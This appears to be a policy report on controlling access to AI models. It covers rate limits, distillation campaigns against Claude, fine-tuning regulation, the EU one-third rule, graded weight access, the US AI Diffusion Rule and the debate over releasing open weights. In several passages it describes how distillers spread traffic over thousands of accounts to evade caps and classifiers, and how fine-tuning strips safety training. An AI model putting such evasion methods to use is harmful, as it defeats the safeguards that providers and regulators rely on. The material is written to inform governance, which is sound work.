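Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including rate limiting, are currently deployable. A second rater independently scored seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed exactly on five, including rate limiting, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit it is 0.53. With only seven items, one changed rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. The rating for rate limiting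 is hardly in doubt, though, because all four providers publish their caps and enforce them every day.

But they enforce them for billing, to prevent abuse and to share out computing capacity. The readiness rating records that the machinery exists. Whether it would stop a given person is a separate question, which Ansari takes up by setting each mechanism against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability. The results for rate limiting are:

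| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deployer, who runs the model or builds a service on it | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner, who retrains the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Rate limiting is rated adequate in two of the table's twelve cells, partial in four and not applicable in six. By these ratings, it works against people with few resources and only hinders everyone else. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody re-rated them.

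The rating for the high-capability deployer, a state or similar body that can run models on its own computers, looks generous. Ansari rates most other controls inadequate here because the deployer can run its own models, but gives rate limiting partial credit on the grounds that it must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A state with its own copy of the weights and enough chips doesn't need one, so the credit makes sense only for a deployer that still depends on somebody else's hosted model.

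Ansari also classes rate limiting as a primary lever for a national regulator, but only a supporting one for international agreements, because each provider applies its caps under domestic law. That seems right, since a government could order every provider on its territory to adopt a cap within weeks. It would then have to decide how high to set the cap, and Ansari doesn't propose a number.

### Distillation as a test case

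Rate limits, if they work at all, should work best against distillation, because it may take millions of answers. Shevlane suggested query quotas in 2022 partly for this reason, and there are now figures to test the idea against.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy from Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

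The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an account on the lowest tier of May 2026 could send in under 14 minutes at 50 requests a minute. A few accounts may have been much busier than average, and Anthropic says that Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. But even if Moonshot had used just 100, each would have sent about 34,000 exchanges, which takes a little over 11 hours at 50 a minute. A single account could have produced DeepSeek's whole total in 50 hours at that rate.

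In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic made a larger accusation, that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes this as the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign ran between April and June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) reports over 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, which one account could make in 23 minutes at the lowest May cap.

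If this campaign lasted 60 days, seven accounts making 72,000 requests a day each would have been enough. With answers of 1,000 tokens and the strictest output cap in that tier (8,000 tokens a minute), it would have taken 42 accounts. The operators used about 25,000. The rate limit can't explain why they needed that many, and a better explanation is that they expected to lose accounts and wanted each one to look ordinary.

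A cap would have had to be very low to matter. Over 60 days, the accounts averaged about 19 exchanges a day each. To halve the total without reducing the number of accounts, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than ten a day. Many paying customers use more than that in a morning, and the operators could have responded by opening more accounts.

These calculations rest on counts by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and also uses the February figures to argue for export controls on chips. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Some of that traffic also went through cloud platforms with different limits, so Anthropic's API caps are only a point of comparison. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise counts, because they would have to be wrong by a factor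 of hundreds before the caps came close to restricting the campaigns.

Anthropic's February account says the companies bought access to Claude through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially in China. The resellers spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A cap on each account doesn't prevent this. Anthropic detected the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and very similar prompts about a few valuable skills. Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can treat them as one user, and a cap on that user would limit the copying. Detection reduces the number of accounts in the volume bound, which a rate limit can't do.

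Detection has to be quick as well. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The US government took up the accusations in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also alleges that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable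 5 that June with a classifier meant to detect distillation, so if the allegation is correct, the classifier and the caps did not prevent Moonshot from taking the data.

Some dates in the advisory conflict. It says that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have had later versions in mind. Either way, the advisory is better evidence that large-scale copying took place than of exactly which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own.

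Distillation isn't illicit in itself. Anthropic notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In their advisory, the agencies also accept that the technique is legitimate and useful in AI research, but they object to its use to extract restricted capabilities in breach of companies' terms. It is less clear how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. The agencies call it the core of those companies' strategy, while Anthropic claimed less in its February account, saying that their advances depend on it "in significant part".

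The advisory recommends three immediate steps for American companies: looking for suspicious patterns, altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, and sharing what they find with one another. It doesn't include a lower cap among these steps, but it does treat volume as a clue. It recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than their price would suggest.

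Altering answers is the most troubling of these steps. The advisory recommends changing them "subtly", so that suspected distillers gain less from the data. Users get a notice when Fable 5's classifiers divert a request to a weaker model, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects of distillation would get worse answers without being told, and so couldn't appeal. The benefit may also be short-lived, since the advisory says the companies already test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

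The case for sharing information between companies is stronger, because distillation campaigns switch providers when one blocks them. Each company counts only its own traffic, so if a distiller takes 5 million answers from each of four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of the total, and none of them can cap the total alone.

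## Can the right to fine-tune be regulated separately from the right to use?

Fine-tuning rights let a customer change what a model does, whereas a rate limit controls how much the customer uses it. A provider that keeps the weights can allow use without allowing fine-tuning. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic customers could generally send requests to the newest models but fine-tune only older ones, if any.

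### Hosted and private fine-tuning

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads a file of examples, usually requests paired with desired answers. The provider trains the model on them, stores the changed weights on its own servers, and gives the customer a model name to use in API requests. Because the customer never holds a copy of the weights, the provider can check the customer before the upload, the data before training, and the model before anyone uses it. It can also switch the model off later.

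Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without the developer's involvement. They choose the data and run the training on their own or rented computers, and the developer may never find out. A licence can forbid certain changes, but the developer has to detect a violation to enforce it.

Researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even by accident. Ansari concluded in 2026 that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, though controls on the provider's platform can remain. For example, a safeguard classifier may still check a hosted model's traffic.

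### What a provider can control

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists controls that a law could require of providers. The earliest is vetting, in which a provider could turn away customers who have previously broken the rules on modification, although it would need a central register to identify them. EU law already requires sellers of chemicals that can be used in bombs to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose.

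A provider can also screen the training data, for example by rejecting files about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate weapons-related data from general biology. Screening also requires the provider to read the customer's files, which a hospital or law firm may not be able to allow. Customers may still find ways around the checks.

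Limits on method and amount need less judgement. In May 2026 a developer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the company offered supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) only on versions of GPT-4.1. It offered reinforcement fine-tuning (learning from scores given to the model's own answers) only on o4-mini. As an example of a limit on amount, Williams and colleagues suggest that a provider block or run extra checks on any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original training. Hardly any customer would reach that limit, so a cap meant to catch ordinary fine-tuning would have to be far lower.

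Before serving the tuned model, the provider can test it with the same dangerous requests it used on the original and compare the answers. It can also leave a safety margin, or "buffer", when deciding whether the original is safe enough to release, because customers will improve on it. That margin may have to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that improve a model after training, including fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

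Finally, the provider can withdraw a tuned model or close the customer's account. This control most clearly distinguishes hosted from private fine-tuning, but it can also hurt honest customers. In the same forum thread, the developer asked whether the money spent on tuning a GPT-4.1 model would be wasted once OpenAI retired it. A law that relied on withdrawal would need to specify when a provider may use it and how a customer can object.

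### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages. It announced an expansion in April 2024 in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), but that page now opens with a notice that the platform is winding down. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

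Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. For GPT-4.1 that date is 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes it on the last possible day will normally get about a week of use, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI has therefore completely separated the right to fine-tune from the right to use on its own servers. But it decided who could keep fine-tuning based on their recent business with the company, while a regulator would care more about whether they were trustworthy.

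Anthropic has offered much less fine-tuning. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its Bedrock service was the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, was Anthropic's smallest model at the time. It is still the only Anthropic model among the 15 listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Fine-tuning can be very valuable to businesses. In a testimonial on Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer reported 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses, though companies choose their own testimonials.

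Seven of the 15 models on Amazon's list belong to Meta's Llama family, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft's cloud service also tunes several open-weight models. If Amazon refuses to tune Llama for a customer, the customer can have it tuned elsewhere. A provider's checks are most effective for closed models, which customers now have the fewest opportunities to fine-tune.

### The European one-third rule

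The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens.

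The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, fill that gap. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

**3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations**

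Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. If a customer retrains the whole model, its size is the same in both calculations, so the rule amounts to a third as much data as the original training used. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the customer would have to train on about 5 trillion more. A company that trains on 50 million tokens of its own documents, three times over, uses 150 million.

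| Modification | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 150 million tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |
| 1% of the original training | 3 × 10²³ | 3% |
| 10% of the original training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| One third of the original training | 10²⁵ | 100% |

Even the 1% row is above the typical case, since Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. The Commission doesn't dispute that the rule applies to very few modifications. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" in the guidelines, and in its *General FAQ* it expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

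The rule has some odd results. In this example, a company could spend 9 × 10²⁴ operations on changing the model, nearly enough for a new model to be presumed a systemic risk, without becoming its provider. If the original developer keeps its compute figures secret and the modifier can neither find them out nor estimate them, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ for any other. In this example, that would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of its true value.

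More seriously, a modification in the top row of the table could weaken the model's safety training without meeting the one-third test. Compute is only an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that even a modification that used little compute had done so. But its FAQ presents one third as the dividing line, and companies will reasonably rely on that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

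A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the modified one counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. A modifier below the threshold has none of a provider's duties. Nobody needs permission to fine-tune, whether above or below the threshold.

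The rule applies only to those other than the original provider. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines and finds that the final version treats any further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. In hosted fine-tuning, it isn't obvious who counts as the modifier. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the company running the servers the modifier. That would be sensible, since that company is the one able to run the checks.

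EU law also gives developers a reason to grant fine-tuning rights. It exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people modify the model as well as use it.

The one-third rule seems to have survived the 2026 revisions. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the amendments that took effect in July and lists no change to the rule. (It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's own document is dated 2025.) But enforcement has changed. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A modifier who counts as a provider could face those penalties.

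### Should the law reach the people who fine-tune?

Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the case for regulating "downstream developers", their term for anyone who modifies another developer's model. A law that makes the original developer train a model to refuse certain requests achieves little if someone else can undo that training without having to explain it to anyone. The original developer can't foresee every modification. And if the law binds only that developer, a regulator who finds a dangerous modified model may have no power over the person who made it. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids it to do itself.

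They recommend voluntary guidance first, then duties on the original developers, with direct duties held in reserve for only a small group of those who fine-tune. In their sketch, this group would be people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. These people would have to register with the authority and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

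In this scheme, compute is only one of several possible warning signs. The authors suggest starting with a "very high" figure, such as 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁴, a tenth of the one-third threshold in the worked example.

The first argument against direct regulation is the number of developers it would cover. By early 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allowed modification, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most downstream developers also have far less money than the companies whose models they adapt. A start-up or university laboratory that had to write a full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that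 a system is safe enough) might give up or ignore the law. Regulators would have to supervise thousands of small organisations, and there may not be enough qualified people to write or review the safety cases.

Small developers may also be unable to comply with such a law. Someone who tunes a model through an API can't inspect its internals and may not know that its safeguards have weakened. The provider can test for that, which is a good argument for putting the duty on the provider. But a provider that is liable for its customers' changes may stop allowing fine-tuning.

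There is also little evidence of harm so far. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete damage "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused it. Duties on the provider are therefore probably enough for hosted models for now, but they can't be enough for models that people download and run themselves.

### What to grade by

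Regulators who grant the right to fine-tune in degrees need a measure for deciding who may do what. Williams and colleagues compare many candidates, including compute, data and tested capability. Purpose should be a candidate too, because vetting depends on it.

| Basis | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fairly easy to measure before training | Misses cheap changes that weaken safeguards |
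| Amount of data | Easy to count | Misses small but harmful datasets |
| Type of data | Picks out sensitive subjects | Hard to classify, and harmless-looking data can still weaken safeguards |
| Purpose | Helps with vetting customers | Hard to verify, and no protection against accidents |
| Tested behaviour | Measures the risk most directly | Available only after training, and only as good as the tests |

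Tested behaviour is the best of these because the other four are untested guesses about what the tuned model will do. Aviation regulators take a similar approach. A company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, while minor changes get lighter treatment.

A provider that hosts the model can automate much of the testing, which weakens the usual objection that testing costs too much. If it sent each tuned model 2,000 test requests and the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the 2 million output tokens would cost $100 at Fable 5's launch price, excluding input and grading. A small firm could afford that. Tests that need human experts, such as careful checks of biological capability, cost far more, so the provider would have to reserve them for fewer cases. It could choose those cases by the amount of compute and type of data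 used in tuning. A customer with a large training run or training data mostly about virology could face closer testing, while one teaching the model a house style would face only the automatic checks. The provider would also have to keep some test questions secret, or a customer could train the model to pass them.

None of this can be enforced on a private copy. A hospital that tunes a downloaded model might test it because the law requires it, but someone deliberately removing the safeguards will not. To be useful, testing of these models has to happen before the developer publishes the weights, and it should include versions the developer has fine-tuned as a hostile user might.

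## Can access to model weights be graded?

Developers can share a model's weights without publishing them. They can let a cloud company host the model, install it on sealed hardware at a customer's site, license a copy, or offer a download to people they approve. Each arrangement leaves the developer some control, but less than if it kept the weights to itself.

### Between one copy and a public download

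| Step | Who holds the weights | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The developer | All use | Everything | Yes, at once |
| Cloud hosting | The developer and a few cloud companies | Whatever the contract allows | The model and its safeguards, with the cloud company's help | Yes, through the cloud company |
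| Sealed hardware | The customer, in encrypted form | Which software is running, and any usage reports | The software, if the customer connects the machine | Yes, by withholding a key, unless someone has broken the seal |
| Licensed copy | The customer | What the customer reports or an audit finds | Only what the customer agrees to install | On paper, but a court may have to enforce it |
| Gated download | Everyone the developer has approved | Who downloaded it | Nothing in existing copies | Only for future downloads |
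| Open release | Anyone | Very little | Nothing in existing copies | No |

Cloud hosting makes little difference to users, but the developer depends on another company's buildings, staff and monitoring. If the cloud company keeps customers' prompts from the developer, the developer can't check them for misuse, and the contract has to specify who will.

With sealed hardware, the developer sends the customer encrypted weights. When the customer's machine starts, a protected part of its processor checks which software is running and signs a report, a process called attestation. If the report shows approved software, the developer's server sends a decryption key that works only inside the protected part. If each key expires after a week, the developer can end access by not sending the next one.

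Sealed hardware is vulnerable because the customer has physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, allows someone with that access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected parts of current server processors. Sealed hardware is therefore a reasonable choice for a bank that wants to keep its data on site, but a poor one for a customer who might want to steal the model.

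A developer that licenses a copy of its model relies on the customer's honesty and security. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Gated downloads have leaked faster. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers whose applications it approved, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum.

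The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak is:

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

If each holder of the weights independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one holder, about 18% with 20 and about 63% with 100. The 1% is only an illustration, and real holders differ a great deal. A developer can grade the chance of losing control of the weights by limiting the number of holders, but a leak does the same damage whichever holder it comes from, because every copy works as well as the original.

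### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US government tried to put some of these steps into export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The count includes fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing data. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights to any country. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

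The bureau chose 10²⁶ because it thought a lower threshold would achieve nothing. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also let people train an open model further without bringing it under the rule, up to the higher of two limits. One was 25% of a training total and the other a fixed number of operations, which the rule's preamble gives as 2 × 10²⁵. (The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives 5 × 10²⁵.)

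Closed models also escaped control if they were less capable than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. This resembles the availability test for satellite images. It made the effective threshold:

**the larger of 10²⁶ and *C***

Here *C* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged on a range of common benchmarks. The threshold could rise as open models improved but never fall below 10²⁶.

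The rule sorted recipients by country. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Companies based anywhere else needed a licence, which the government would presume it should refuse. An Indian company had almost no chance of getting a copy, although an American company could store one in India. Nobody could store one in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

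The controls on chips were more finely graded than those on weights. Most countries outside the partner list could import advanced chips up to a national quota, while embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. The government can ration chips because a country with 50,000 of them can do more than a country with 500, but it can't ration weights in the same way because anyone with one copy can make as many more as they want.

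The rule also did not restrict use of a hosted model. People in India, and even in China, could still send requests through an API wherever the developer offered one. The bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored while still letting people abroad use the models, which applies Shevlane's idea of structured access to export law.

One of the security conditions limited how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI laws, shows that the company storing the weights had to review every such interface, work out the data rate it needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap it there. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

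For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, the six-month rate is:

**10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second**

The cap allows about 16,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes of text per token. A busy commercial service sends more than that, so it would have needed the narrow API. The cap protects against a thief who smuggles the weights out through a legitimate connection, but it would not prevent distillation, which does not require access to the weights.

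The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the regulations would stay unchanged until the department published a notice in the Federal Register. On 7 August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still showed the rule's provisions on model weights in the federal code.

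A company that sends controlled weights abroad is therefore relying on an instruction to officials, which a later government could withdraw without writing a new rule. The Diffusion Rule's scope is also a poor guide to how far the government will go. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this order covered access through an API, which the Diffusion Rule did not.

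### What 10²⁶ would have caught

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave a figure that can be used to test the threshold. He wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the post. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's count of operations includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage.

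4E091 would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic could have sent their weights to a company in almost any country without a licence under that entry, though other export rules might still have applied.

The threshold might still have covered the most dangerous models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, the rule would have covered the two models that worried the US government most in 2026. McCandlish's statement also gives no figures for other developers.

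The larger problem is that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability keeps falling as model designs and training methods improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified using operations as its measure by saying that more computing produces better performance for a fixed model design. But in the same document, it credited closed developers with proprietary advances that get more capability from the same computing power, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

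Suppose better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by January 2027. To keep covering models of that ability, the government would have had to lower the threshold to roughly the EU's level within two years. The Diffusion Rule's automatic adjustment could only raise the threshold.

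The same error would have weakened the chip quotas. The rule set a default quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million, in the processing score that the chip rules use, and meant this to let a country develop any model short of the frontier. For chips working on 16-bit values, that is about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If a developer could use the whole quota at 40% efficiency, the training time for a model at the threshold would be:

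**10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 4.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or 59 days**

A single developer probably would not have received a country's whole quota. But if some frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a country could have trained one with the chips the rule allowed, and 4E091 would not have applied to that model.

A regulator could measure what a model has learned instead of counting operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, however much computing power went into training it. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement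 learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would treat two versions of a model the same even if reinforcement learning had made one much better at hacking.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act also favours open models, but only below a certain level of risk. The provider of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

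Many models that people call open don't meet this test. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that restrict companies above a certain size. Meta's licences for its Llama models require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the models would probably fail.

The exemption ends at systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. The two laws treat the same models quite differently:

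| Model | US Diffusion Rule, if enforced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, below 10²⁵ operations | No licence | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Open-source, above 10²⁵ | No licence | Systemic-risk duties |
| Closed, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | No licence | Systemic-risk duties |
| Closed, above 10²⁶ | Licence for export, unless an open model is as capable | Systemic-risk duties |

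The European approach makes more sense as safety regulation, because publishing a model doesn't make it less dangerous. But the duties are hard to carry out after an open release. A provider can test the model beforehand and collect incident reports, but it can't fix a fault in copies that other people hold.

Neither the AI Act nor the Diffusion Rule rewards a developer for choosing an intermediate level of access. The AI Act's exemption requires public weights, so a developer that gives its weights only to vetted universities doesn't qualify. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. US encryption rules have the same oddity, but it is worse for model weights, because a developer put off by the licence requirement could publish them instead, the one step it can never reverse.

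### How long a restriction stays useful

Restricting one model's weights loses most of its value once people can download something equally capable. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, but by less than they used to. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the lag was about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average at about three months. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between them. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and open-weight models have since remained some months behind.

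A lag measured between release dates leaves out the time a developer holds a model before releasing it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. If a developer holds a model for three months before release, and an open model matches it three months after release, the developer's weights are worth stealing for six months, and the developer has to secure them from the start of training.

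The lag also varies by subject. An open model may match a closed one on general benchmarks but be much weaker at virology, in which case restricting the closed model would still be useful in that field. Distillation can shorten the lag. If the US agencies are right that Chinese companies have trained models on answers from American ones, restricting access to the weights protects a model's capabilities only to the extent that the provider prevents this use of its API.

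Lower training costs could shorten it further. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure is bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, because smaller ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Smaller clusters might not be enough on their own, since a developer also needs the methods that make such efficient training possible. Companies keep many of these methods secret, but they also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

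Withholding a model's weights for a few months can still help a lot if people use the time to prepare. Software companies can fix many security flaws in that time, which is why cyber defenders got Claude Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5. Stockpiling a vaccine or installing better ventilation takes years, so a short delay is a much better defence against hacking than against engineered disease, unless governments use each delay to make progress on the slower work.

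### Whether to release at all

Supporters of open weights argue first that they help research. Someone with the weights can examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment exactly and keep using the same version after the developer has retired it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons for its exemption, citing small groups that study safety or develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies that built leading translation applications on open models. It noted that the weights of closed models are available only to the developer, those who negotiate with it and those who steal them.

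Toh and Jain, who oppose open release at the frontier, accept most of this case. The benefits they list are private use on a customer's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits, a wider spread of economic value, and less dependence on a few providers. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user in the world. A business that ran an open model on its own machines could have kept using it.

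Toh and Jain argue against releasing the most capable models because nobody can correct a mistake after release. A developer can test a model thoroughly before publishing it, but can't test the versions that other people will make. Someone can remove the safety training, give the model tools to act on its own and upload the result, which someone else may then change again. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200. With a weak model, the worst outcome is tolerable and the benefits outweigh it. As models become more capable, the possible harm grows, and the developer still can't do anything about it.

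This argument is more convincing than a general objection to openness, but it leaves out what people can already download. If three open models can explain how to break into a certain kind of network, a fourth adds little risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if the evidence changed.

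Comparing each release with what is already available excuses every developer except the first to publish a model with a new dangerous ability, and that developer can say that a rival would have done the same within months. If everyone reasons this way, open models can reach any level of danger through steps that each looked small at the time. The first release at each new level therefore needs the most scrutiny.

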